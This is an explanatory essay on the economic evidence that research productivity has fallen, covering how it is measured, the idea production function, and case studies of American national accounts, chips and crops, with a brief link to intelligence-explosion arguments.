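# Diminishing returns to research and development: the evidence, and what it implies for an intelligence explosion

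## What research productivity means and how it is measured

Research and development (R&D) has diminishing returns when each further unit of research effort yields less technological progress than the one before. Economists have argued since the 1990s over whether this is true of modern economies, because the answer affects their models of long-run growth and their view of what a research subsidy can achieve. A newer debate about artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question and draws on the same measurements. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their capability grows very rapidly. A common objection is that ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so the rapid growth would not last.

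Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021). Charles Jones is a Stanford economist whose papers appear throughout this literature. His early paper *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) shows how steady the growth was. Jones fitted a trend line to American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line overestimated actual income by only about 5%.

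Research effort rose sharply. In the same paper, Jones counted fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in American R&D in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Population growth explains only part of the increase, since Jones (2002) estimated that the share of American workers in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993. The economy grew no faster even though several times as many people were looking for new ideas.

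### What goes on top of the fraction

Measuring research productivity requires a measure of progress and a measure of effort. For progress, most economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth using a method that Robert Solow published in 1957. They take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns two thirds of income and capital one third. Labour then accounts for about 0.7 points of output growth and capital for 1 point, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

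A residual of this kind reflects not only invention but also better management and the movement of workers from bad firms to good ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020), the central paper in the modern debate, Bloom, Jones and colleagues acknowledge the effect of reallocation but doubt that any reasonable correction would change the overall picture. For single technologies, they replace TFP with more tangible measures, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a cornfield.

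Research productivity is the percentage growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the research effort that produced it. If one team raises crop yields from 100 to 102 bushels per acre and a later team of the same size raises them from 200 to 202, the later team has added the same amount but has half the research productivity. Bloom and colleagues adopt this convention, and remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series published a short comment questioning why proportional growth should be the benchmark. The question is fair, and the best defence of the convention is that living standards have grown by a roughly constant percentage, so a theory of growth has to explain percentages. But a fall in research productivity does not by itself mean that researchers achieve less in absolute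 terms, and for some technologies they achieve far more.

### Why economists divide spending by wages

Statistical agencies and company accounts mostly record research in dollars, but a dollar in 1950 isn't directly comparable to a dollar today. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could hire. For the wage, they use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when a skilled worker earns $100,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, even if it employs only 50 people and spends the rest on equipment.

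The method also adjusts for differences in talent. If firms hire the most talented people first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to the count of researchers. A fall in researchers' average talent is therefore not measured as a fall in what a given researcher can find.

The main reason for using wages is to measure research effort in people, because the hypothesis being tested is that a constant number of people can keep an economy growing at a constant rate. Adjusting for consumer prices or the GDP price index does not do this. As living standards improve in a growing economy, wages rise faster than prices, so a research team of fixed size costs more every year in inflation-adjusted dollars. If wages outpace prices by 2% a year, the team costs about 2.7 times as much after fifty years. If the team delivers the same growth throughout, its research productivity measured in inflation-adjusted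 dollars falls by 63%, even though its productivity measured in people has not changed.

Dividing research spending by prices rather than wages shows a decline in research productivity even when there is none, and makes any real decline look steeper. But research effort has grown a great deal even when spending is divided by wages, so the finding that productivity has fallen doesn't depend on this choice. The blog Nintil redid the analysis with consumer prices and reached the same conclusion as the original paper. The deflator matters more when comparing how fast productivity fell in two studies, because part of the difference may only reflect wage growth.

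The wage measure also has weaknesses. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. The graduate wage would then understate the cost of a researcher of fixed quality, and the count of effective researchers would be too high. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the graduate wage with GDP per person, which, unlike the GDP price index, rises with living standards. A harder case is research that consists largely of buying equipment whose price is falling fast, as the price of computing has, because the wage is a poor guide to how much more of it the laboratory can buy.

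### Three meanings of "return"

People often say that the return to research has fallen, or that it remains high, without saying which return they mean. Research productivity is growth per unit of research. A company deciding on its budget cares about its marginal return to research spending, the extra yearly output it gains from one more dollar of accumulated research. A government deciding on a subsidy should care about the social return, the gain from a dollar of research to everyone, including those who did not pay for it. These three measures can move in different directions.

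Suppose an economy with an output of $1 trillion spends 2% of it, or $20 billion, on research. The research raises output by 1% a year, or $10 billion, so each dollar spent adds 50 cents to yearly output. Seventy years later, wages and the workforce have both doubled, so output is $4 trillion. The economy still spends 2% on research, now $80 billion, and the research still raises output by 1% a year, now $40 billion. A dollar of research still adds 50 cents to yearly output. But at twice the old wage, $80 billion hires twice as many researchers as before to produce the same 1% growth, so research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, has halved.

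The dollar return holds steady because the economy grows. An idea that makes production 1% more efficient is worth four times as much when production is four times as large, and it costs nothing extra to use on the larger scale. The extra output per dollar in this example equals the growth rate divided by the share of output that goes to research. It stays constant as long as both of those do, while research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises without a rise in growth.

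Actual history is less favorable than the example, because the share of American workers in R&D tripled. With flat growth, that would cut the extra output per dollar to a third. Research productivity fell much more than that, because the workforce grew as well. The calculation also credits research with all growth and yields an average return, whereas firms and governments want to know the return on the *next* dollar.

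A firm's marginal return can stay high for a similar reason, because a company with a larger market spreads each improvement over more sales. But the firm's gain differs from society's. Rivals copy the idea, later inventors build on it, and customers often pay less than the product is worth to them, all of which raise the social return above the private one. Other effects lower the social return relative to the private one. Part of the firm's gain may be sales taken from a competitor whose older product has lost its value, and two firms racing for one patent may both pay for the same discovery. So a study that finds healthy returns in company accounts does not refute one that finds falling research productivity in the national accounts, and falling research productivity does not show that a country spends too much on research.

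### From Romer's model to Jones's objection

The theory of growth that dominated the 1990s assumed constant research productivity. Its best-known version is Paul Romer's model of 1990, which starts from the observation that ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use one at the same time. A million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program needs inventing only once. Romer combined this with an equation for where ideas come from, which in simplified form is

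growth of A = α × S

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Dividing both sides by S shows that α is research productivity. With S fixed, technology grows at the same percentage rate for ever. If a subsidy doubles the number of researchers, it doubles the growth rate, also for ever. Romer chose this form largely for convenience, and he left it to future evidence whether research opportunities were in fact running down.

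Jones argued in 1995 that the evidence already contradicted the claim that TFP growth is proportional to the number of researchers. A fivefold rise in researchers should have brought a fivefold rise in TFP growth, but he found no clear trend in the United States or Germany over the postwar decades, and a downward one in France and Japan. Pooling the four countries to allow for technology crossing borders changes nothing, he said, since research rose in every one of them and TFP growth did not. He also doubted that some harmful trend had cancelled the benefit of the extra researchers, because it would have had to grow exponentially, at just the right speed, for forty years, and he could think of no plausible candidate.

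His estimates of long-run income growth are imprecise. The difference in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. But even a rise of 1.88 points would only double a growth rate of just under 2%, and the model required a far larger increase.

To fix this, Jones kept Romer's account of why firms do research but changed the equation. His companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), presents a version in which growth still comes from R&D, but the long-run growth rate depends on quantities such as population growth, which research policy does not control.

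Later in the decade, several economists, including Peter Howitt and Pietro Peretto, defended constant research productivity by proposing that a larger economy also makes more kinds of products. If the number of products rises in step with the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before, and research productivity *per product* can be constant while the national figure falls. National data are not enough to settle this, which is why Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies and firms.

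### The idea production function

The equation that relates new ideas to research effort and to the technology already reached goes by the name of the idea production function. A general version, which Jones uses in his 2021 survey and which covers both Romer's case and his own, is

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 and β (beta) to 0 gives Romer's model. A positive β means that each percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last.

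To see what steady growth requires, suppose that A grows at a constant rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel exactly when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that growth can stay steady while research productivity falls, provided that research effort keeps growing. With λ = 1 and β = 3, for instance, technology grows by 1.5% a year if the number of effective researchers grows by 4.5% a year.

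If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Starting from 1.5% a year with β = 3.4, the growth rate would fall to half in about twenty years and to a third in about forty. Because the share of people who do research cannot rise indefinitely, in this theory long-run growth depends on population growth, unless something other than people can do the research.

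The return to research, r = λ/β, is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort. At r = 1/3, a country that doubles its research effort and keeps it doubled ends up with technology 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Growth speeds up during the transition and then returns to its old rate, whereas in Romer's model the boost to growth is permanent.

### Duplication and depletion

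λ and β both describe diminishing returns, but they concern different things. λ measures how much more is discovered when research effort rises by 1% at a given moment. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another, as when five laboratories chase the same molecule. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises the flow of discoveries by only 68%. β measures how fast research productivity falls as technology advances: a 1% higher level of technology lowers it by β%. The cause here is depletion. Earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, and newcomers must learn more before they can add anything.

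If a government halved its research workforce, crowding would ease at once and each remaining researcher would become more productive. Depletion would not change, because past discoveries would still have been made.

β is also a net figure. Past discoveries help researchers as well as leaving them harder problems, since they supply better instruments and better theories. Jones shows where the balance tips by rewriting the equation in absolute gains. When β is below 1, a given team adds more to technology in absolute terms as the field advances, though less in percentage terms. When β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. His reading of the American aggregate data is a β of about 3, which goes some way towards answering the complaint about percentages: for the economy as a whole, research has become harder on either benchmark.

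Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They argue that dividing by wages already accounts for declining talent, and that crowding should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year. They add that economists do not agree on the right value, and that λ could exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough. Setting λ to 0.75 makes most of their measured declines roughly a quarter slower, but research productivity still falls in nearly all cases.

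The estimate of β, however, depends on the value assumed for λ. Dividing the long-run growth rate of technology by that of research effort gives r, but does not determine λ and β separately. An economist who assumes λ = 1 and finds β = 3 would have found β = 2.25 from the same steady trends by assuming λ = 0.75. Estimates of r are therefore more reliable than estimates of β, at least where growth has been steady. The separate values of λ and β also matter for forecasting the effects of a sudden increase in research effort, because crowding takes effect at once and depletion only as technology advances.

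### A worked example, and the problem of units

If λ is 1, each doubling of technology multiplies the number of researchers needed to sustain the same percentage growth by 2^β. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so each doubling of TFP multiplies the number of researchers needed by about 10.6. For the density of computer chips, they put β at 0.2, so each doubling multiplies the number needed by about 1.15, which means that research productivity falls by about 13%.

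Research productivity in chips nevertheless fell about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It fell only 13% with each doubling of chip density, but density doubled roughly every two years, or about twenty-one times over the period, whereas TFP takes decades to double even once. Because β is so far below 1 for chips, an effective researcher in 2014 still added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip in a year as one in 1971, on the paper's figures.

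The same history of the chip industry can give very different values of β, depending on the units used to measure technology. A low β for transistor density therefore doesn't establish that chip research suffers far less from diminishing returns than research in general, although Bloom and colleagues draw that conclusion. Density goes up with the square of how finely a manufacturer can draw lines on silicon, so when density doubles, fineness improves by only 41%. Someone who tracked fineness would see half the growth rate, with the same researchers and the same proportional fall in research productivity, and would report a β of 0.4, twice the figure for density. If each doubling of density made a chip only 20% more valuable to its users, β measured by value would be about 0.76.

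The values of β and r depend on how technology is measured, but the annual rate at which research productivity falls and the growth of research effort do not. For chips, r would be 5 if technology is measured by density, 2.5 by fineness and about 1.3 by value. Jones's model has a separate term, σ, for how strongly technology raises output, and long-run income growth depends on the ratio λσ/β. Changing the measure of technology changes σ and β in the same proportion, so the predicted income growth does not change.

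A β for chip density and a β for TFP are therefore on different scales, and comparing them directly is little help in judging which field is closer to exhaustion. This problem especially affects arguments about an intelligence explosion, because they depend on whether r exceeds 1. The value of r is meaningful in those arguments only if the unit of technology matches what an improvement contributes to further research.

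## Evidence from national accounts

Improvements in chips and seeds have no common unit, but both eventually raise a country's output, where they can be measured together as total factor productivity (TFP). Bloom and colleagues start with the American economy as a whole before turning to individual technologies and firms.

### The American calculation

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by average growth in total factor productivity in each decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, with the last decade extended to 2014. It uses estimates by the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for private business from 1950 onwards. The official series treats past research as a kind of capital and subtracts its contribution, as it does for machines and buildings. The paper adds the contribution of research back because it is part of the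 progress being measured.

They measure research effort by investment in intellectual property products, a category in the national accounts. Most of this is R&D, but it also includes software, music, books and films. They divide the total by the graduate wage to get the number of effective researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", in its 2017 working paper version, estimates that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The published 2020 version keeps the 41-fold fall and adds that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

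Most of the fall in research productivity comes from rising research effort. Effort rose 23-fold, which would have lowered productivity 23-fold even if growth had stayed constant. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The result therefore depends little on the long-debated question of whether American growth has slowed since the 1970s.

Errors in measuring effort matter much more, and the data are weakest for the earliest years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) points out that R&D figures are usually missing before the Second World War and that formal R&D covers only a fraction of innovative activity. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) If much invention in the 1930s happened in workshops that recorded no research budget, part of the 23-fold rise reflects only better record-keeping.

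Starting later avoids most of this problem. Between the 1960s and the 2000s research productivity fell 8-fold, or about 5.2% a year, almost the same rate as over the whole period, so the poor early data don't seem to explain the decline. The decline was uneven, though. In the 1990s TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose, so research productivity edged up. From the 1980s to the 2000s it fell only 1.7-fold, or about 2.7% a year, and all of that fall came from rising effort.

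### Germany and China

In 2020, the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the exercise for Germany and China. Their estimates often appear alongside the American national figure, but they come from individual firms' records. The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* describes how they divided each firm's growth in sales, employment, stock-market value and sales per worker by its number of effective researchers. They averaged over ten years to smooth out the business cycle, then compared one decade with the next.

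The German data come from an innovation survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, and the Chinese data from all 3,947 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2001 and 2019. The analysis could use only firms observed in two consecutive decades, which left 1,121 in Germany and 516 in China. The sample therefore consists of firms that stayed in business, and firms often grow more slowly as they age, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find.

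German research productivity fell by 5.2% a year, which halves it in about 13 years. That is very close to the American figure, but the make-up is different. German research effort rose by only 3.3% a year, so roughly two percentage points of the decline came from slower growth of the firms. The method cannot show whether they grew more slowly because their research achieved less, they took fewer customers from rivals, or they picked up less from other people's research.

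In China research productivity fell by 23.8% a year, a rate that halves it in about three years. The end of catch-up growth explains this better than depletion, which would mean that Chinese firms used up their opportunities more than four times as fast as German ones. A firm that starts far behind can grow quickly by copying foreign products and buying foreign machines, with hardly any researchers of its own. Dividing that growth by a very small research staff gives a very high figure for research productivity, although the research had little to do with the growth. Once the firm has copied what it can, it needs laboratories, and its measured research productivity falls sharply.

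The Chinese numbers fit this account. Effective researchers in the sample grew by 21.9% a year, so nearly all of the measured 23.8% annual decline in research productivity comes from the build-up of research from a low base. Boeing and Hünermund also compared 2010–14 with 2015–19, after large-scale research had begun, and found a decline of only 7.3% a year. The OECD essay takes this as a sign that China was approaching the technological frontier. The 7.3% is rough because it rests on two five-year windows, but it is a much better guide than the 23.8% to how research productivity behaves in a country that has to invent for itself.

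### Percentages or absolute gains

All of these estimates count progress in percentages. American corn yields have risen in roughly a straight line for decades, by something like 1.5 to 2 bushels an acre each year. At the lower figure, the yearly gain is 2.5% when an acre yields 60 bushels and 1% when it yields 150, so a fixed number of breeders would show a 60% fall in research productivity. (Research on corn breeding in fact expanded a great deal, so its productivity fell on either yardstick.)

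Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the same problem affects the national figures. American TFP has also followed a straight line since 1950. Bloom and colleagues measure life expectancy in years gained, on the grounds that it rises in a straight line, but measure TFP in percentages, which Guzey and colleagues consider inconsistent.

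The best evidence for linear growth in TFP comes from *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022). The paper fitted two models to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, one with a constant percentage growth rate and one with a constant yearly increment, and used each to forecast 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential forecast was much too high. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the yearly increment is about 0.0245. That is growth of 2.45% at the start and about half as much forty years later, when TFP has doubled. On this view, American productivity growth has not slowed, and the percentage rate has fallen only because the same increment is added to a higher level each year. Philippon repeated the exercise for 23 countries with data going back to 1890, and the additive model forecast better in every one.

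In a 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues put the idea to a harder test. They start with a 90% weight on the exponential model and 10% on the additive model, then revise the weights according to how well each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead. The additive model's weight stays near 10% until about the 1970s, then climbs close to 100%. The additive model also does better in most other countries, though the result for China is ambiguous. In the abstract of the NBER version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with it.

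A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a critique that the additive model does better on recent data because of how it treats random errors, while exponential growth fits longer periods better. Some of the same criticism applies to the 2026 test, which pairs additive growth with errors of constant size and exponential growth with errors that grow in proportion to TFP. But the additive model also did better when the forecasts were compared by average squared error alone, which ignores what each model assumes about uncertainty. Linear growth therefore seems to describe American TFP since the war better than exponential growth does.

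Research productivity still falls when it is measured by absolute gains in TFP instead of percentage growth. Converting the fall from percentage to absolute terms means dividing it by the factor by which TFP rose. On Philippon's straight line, TFP was about 70% higher in the mid-2000s than in the mid-1960s, so the 8-fold fall between those decades becomes a little under 5-fold. Each researcher still added much less than before, because the yearly gain stayed the same while the number of researchers multiplied. Philippon accepts that additive growth "does not necessarily solve the research productivity puzzle".

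The remaining disagreement is about research effort. Jones and colleagues suggest that their results imply a β of about 1, where absolute gains per researcher hold steady, whereas Charles Jones's figure is about 3. Linear growth in TFP implies a β of 1 only if research effort was constant, and a higher β if effort was rising. The 2026 paper leaves effort out because its authors distrust the R&D data, and they have good reason to distrust the early figures. But a β of 1 would require effort to have been roughly flat since the war, which is ruled out by the fivefold rise in American researchers between 1950 and the late 1980s.

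In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed alongside their essay, Bloom and his co-authors defend the use of percentages by pointing to the exponential rise in living standards. They add that if a technology improves only in a straight line while research on it grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve.

People judge living standards in percentages. An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to someone who earns $10,000 than to someone who earns $100,000, so an economy that adds the same amount every year improves lives by a smaller proportion each time. Percentage growth is therefore the right measure for asking whether a fixed number of researchers can keep incomes growing at 2% a year, and by that measure they cannot. The smaller, absolute fall is more relevant to the popular claim that good ideas are running out, though even it depends on treating a unit of TFP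 as a fixed quantity of ideas. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, which Clancy wrote for the OECD, finds considerable agreement about what the data show when they are "measured in a particular way"; the disagreement is mostly over what to call it.

In Philippon's model, additive TFP growth makes output per hour rise by a larger amount each year, because firms invest in more capital when technology improves and the two effects multiply. The percentage growth of output per hour still drifts towards zero.

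### Whether new fields replace old ones

Research might become harder within every field and still be no harder overall, if people keep opening new fields. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist writing a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes. That economist could have found real diminishing returns in vacuum tubes without being able to foresee the transistor. New fields might even become easier to open, since each generation inherits more tools and scientific knowledge.

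In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Nicholas Bloom largely agreed with the premise, calling it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down. He said the question was whether enough new ones appear to compensate. To answer it, Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones, from steam power to gene editing. In the idea production function, A is then the number of products, and S is the number of researchers in the country. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, national growth would have risen in line with the total number of researchers, but it did not.

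The answer is a good one, and it also shows why both the national figures and the case studies are needed. The new-fields objection allows research productivity to fall for each product but not for the country, which is the reverse of Howitt and Peretto's objection. Either objection can be used to defend constant research productivity against one kind of evidence, but neither can explain a decline in both.

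New fields do seem to have raised growth substantially in the past. Philippon finds that American TFP has followed a straight line since 1890 with one break, around 1930. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the yearly gain was about 0.017 before the break and 0.057 after it, more than three times as much. He links the change to the spread of electric power and the internal combustion engine. Much rougher British data show earlier breaks, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830, so growth over three centuries looks like a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before.

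This gives the new-fields view some support over the very long run, but it also shows that such changes are rare. Computers and the internet have produced no comparable break in the American series, although far more people were doing research when they arrived than in the 1930s. Another technology as general as electricity could make the line steeper again, but three breaks are too few to predict another, and nothing in the record suggests that hiring more researchers causes one.

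### What TFP cannot show

The answer to the new-fields objection works only if TFP measures what the new fields produce, and Guzey and colleagues think it does this very badly. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled and nobody believes that Italy had lost technical knowledge.

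Recessions and misdirected investment lower TFP, and other changes raise it without any invention. Philippon cites work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who attribute 20 to 40% of American growth in output per worker over about sixty years to better use of talent, as women and black men entered occupations that had been closed to them. Ten-year averages do not remove influences that last for decades. We therefore can't tell from the national figures how much of the growth in any period came from research, and comparisons between neighbouring decades deserve little weight.

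GDP also measures free products poorly. A household that once bought an encyclopedia and now reads Wikipedia is better informed, but GDP no longer includes the sale. A search engine counts towards GDP mainly through its advertising revenue, which may be a small part of its value to users. If inventors have moved towards free products, measured TFP growth understates recent progress more than it understated past progress.

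An error in measured TFP growth would have to be very large to account for the fall in research productivity. For research productivity to have stayed at its 1960s level, TFP growth in the 2000s would have to have been about 8% a year, eight times the measured rate of around 1%. Guzey and colleagues ask readers who earn $200,000 whether they would rather lose the internet or half their salary. Someone who would give up the $100,000 in effect values the internet as much as a doubling of their income. Spread over thirty years, a doubling is about 2.3% a year, which is substantial but only a third of the missing seven percentage points. Guzey and colleagues also met online, and most people depend on the internet less than they do.

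The measures of effort and progress also cover different things, which could matter as much. The count of effective researchers includes people who develop films, free software and medicines that lengthen retirement, but little of what they achieve appears in TFP. If the share of research aimed at things TFP does count had halved since the 1960s, research productivity would have fallen 4-fold rather than 8-fold. Nobody has a good estimate of that share. Research productivity would still have declined under any plausible correction, but the size of the decline is much less certain than a figure like 5.1% a year suggests.

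TFP also cannot show whether researchers are making fewer discoveries, or making as many as ever while firms get less growth out of each one. Either would appear in national accounts as the same fall in research productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that patents per unit of research input have risen in American firms, while the growth that patents do not account for has declined.

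## Evidence from chips, crops and medicines

Studying one technology at a time avoids some of the problems with national accounts, because economists can compare a direct measure of progress with the research aimed at it. Bloom and colleagues did this for computer chips, four crops and several kinds of medical research. Their results are also a test of Howitt and Peretto's defence of constant research productivity.

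### Chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, so their result depends entirely on the number of researchers needed to sustain it.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing total research spending by the graduate wage. The total covers 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. It includes firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild, because omitting them would understate early research. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the 1971 total. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so the paper counts only part of their budgets, based on the share of their patents that concern semiconductors.

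The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Adjusting each firm's research for the semiconductor share of its patents, which at Intel dropped from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, reduces the fall to 8-fold. Giving less weight to conglomerates and to newer makers of memory and other specialised chips can raise it to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, mostly because Intel grew from a start-up into a very large company.

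β is nonetheless only 0.2, because research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. The same calculation for the whole economy divides about 5 by 1.5, which gives a β above 3.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research quickly. With the same β, if the number of researchers had grown by only 3% a year, density would have grown by 15% and research productivity would have fallen by 3%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand drove the expansion, because so many industries use chips that better ones were worth paying for even as each doubling cost more. The yearly fall in research productivity depends heavily on how fast a field's budget grew, so it is a poor guide to how close the field is to exhaustion.

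Guzey and colleagues argue that the 18-fold figure includes much research unrelated to density. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia account for about 102,000 effective researchers in the 2014 count, yet all three design chips and pay other companies to make them. Other firms in the data develop image sensors, power supplies and radio chips, for which density often matters little.

They also show that four assumptions could remove the decline. They start with the 8-fold count and suppose that half of the remaining research concerns other uses of semiconductors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. They then suppose that software companies have hired away so many gifted engineers that the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas as in the 1970s, which leaves no rise. Finally, they suppose that firms have become so old and bureaucratic that their research is half as effective, which would mean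 that ideas have become twice as easy to find.

Cutting the figure to 8-fold or even 4-fold seems reasonable. The assumption about talent has much less support. Dividing by wages should already correct for some of the loss of talent, though not all of it, because pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, soon to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. But the fourfold loss rests on a fall in the typical researcher's ability from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile, which nobody has measured. And if bureaucracy makes researchers less effective, that helps explain why research productivity fell, but doesn't show that the fall was a measurement error.

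Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors also reject the idea that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Research productivity in chips almost certainly fell, by a factor of roughly 4 to 18. If it fell 4-fold, β would be a little under 0.1.

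Density may also be too narrow a measure of progress. Clancy's review for the OECD cites an essay by Kressel, who agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder. But he points out that much research now goes into other improvements, such as energy efficiency. Comparing all chip research with gains in density alone therefore leaves out part of what the research achieved.

### Crops

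Bloom and colleagues measure progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the growth of average American yields over the following five years, after smoothing out the effects of weather. Their narrow measure of research effort counts only research on seeds, including cross-breeding and genetic modification, while their broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Both include public and private spending.

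| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, seeds only | Yearly change in research productivity, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Yearly change in research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | −9.9% | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | −7.3% | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |

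Of the eight cases, research productivity rises only for cotton when crop protection research is included. Cotton yields grew almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while this broad measure of research effort rose only 1.7-fold. On the narrow measure, research productivity in cotton falls because research spending on seeds rose more than tenfold.

The broad measure is probably better, because a farmer's yield depends on protecting the crop as well as on the seed, and some seed research now serves the same purpose as sprays by making plants resistant to insects. The narrow measure counts a shift in research from sprays to seeds as an increase in effort, even if the total stays the same. For corn, research productivity fell 52-fold on the narrow measure and 12-fold on the broad one.

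Neither measure accounts for research that only maintains yields. Guzey and colleagues point out that weeds and pests evolve resistance, so yields would fall if research stopped. A team that invents a new herbicide every ten years, just as the old one fails, may be as inventive as ever even though yields do not rise.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) develop this into a broader criticism. They object that Bloom and colleagues compare research with productivity growth from almost the same time and assume that the benefits of research last for ever. In the standard models of farm research, a year's research takes many years to have its full effect, because breeders must develop a variety and farmers must adopt it. The effect then fades as pests adapt and better varieties arrive, and disappears after 35 years in one widely used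 model and 50 in another.

In these models, a constant research budget eventually only replaces knowledge that has gone out of date. Farm productivity then stops growing unless the budget grows, even if each dollar of research is as useful as ever. Alston and Pardey therefore agree that productivity growth per unit of scientific effort has "no doubt" gone down, but they deny that this shows a decline in what scientists can do.

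Both sides conclude that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain steady percentage growth, but they disagree about why. Bloom and colleagues attribute it to depletion, while Alston and Pardey attribute it at least partly to the constant need to replace old knowledge.

Research takes years to affect harvests, but if research effort grows at a steady rate, comparing this year's yields with the effort of twenty years ago changes the level of research productivity, not how fast it falls. For wheat, allowing for the delay makes measured effort grow faster. Alston and Pardey find that annual spending on wheat breeding rose from under $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, in 2019 prices. The stock of knowledge they calculate from past spending grew nearly fivefold.

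Their evidence on wheat breeding is more telling. American farmers planted 33 named varieties of wheat in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties a year entered use in the 1920s, 20 or 30 in the late 1980s, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat has stayed at around 200 since 1970. New varieties per unit of accumulated research fell until the early 1990s, then levelled off and rose. Applications for legal protection of new varieties, measured in the same way, were flat and then rose.

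A new variety isn't necessarily a large improvement, though. Since 1970 American law has given breeders patent-like rights over new varieties, which gives seed companies a reason to release more of them. Wheat yields have grown only linearly while the number of new varieties has risen, so each variety now goes with a smaller gain in yield than before. Alston and Pardey reply that many varieties adapt wheat to local conditions or keep up with disease, which is useful work that average yields understate. They have shown that breeders produce more varieties than before, but not that each is worth as much.

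The data on research effort also conflict. Bloom and colleagues report that research on wheat seeds rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009, while Alston and Pardey find that the number of scientists stayed flat over that period. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the growth rate of wheat yields roughly halved. If the number of scientists was constant, research productivity would therefore have fallen by a factor of about 2, rather than the factor of 12 that they report for seed research.

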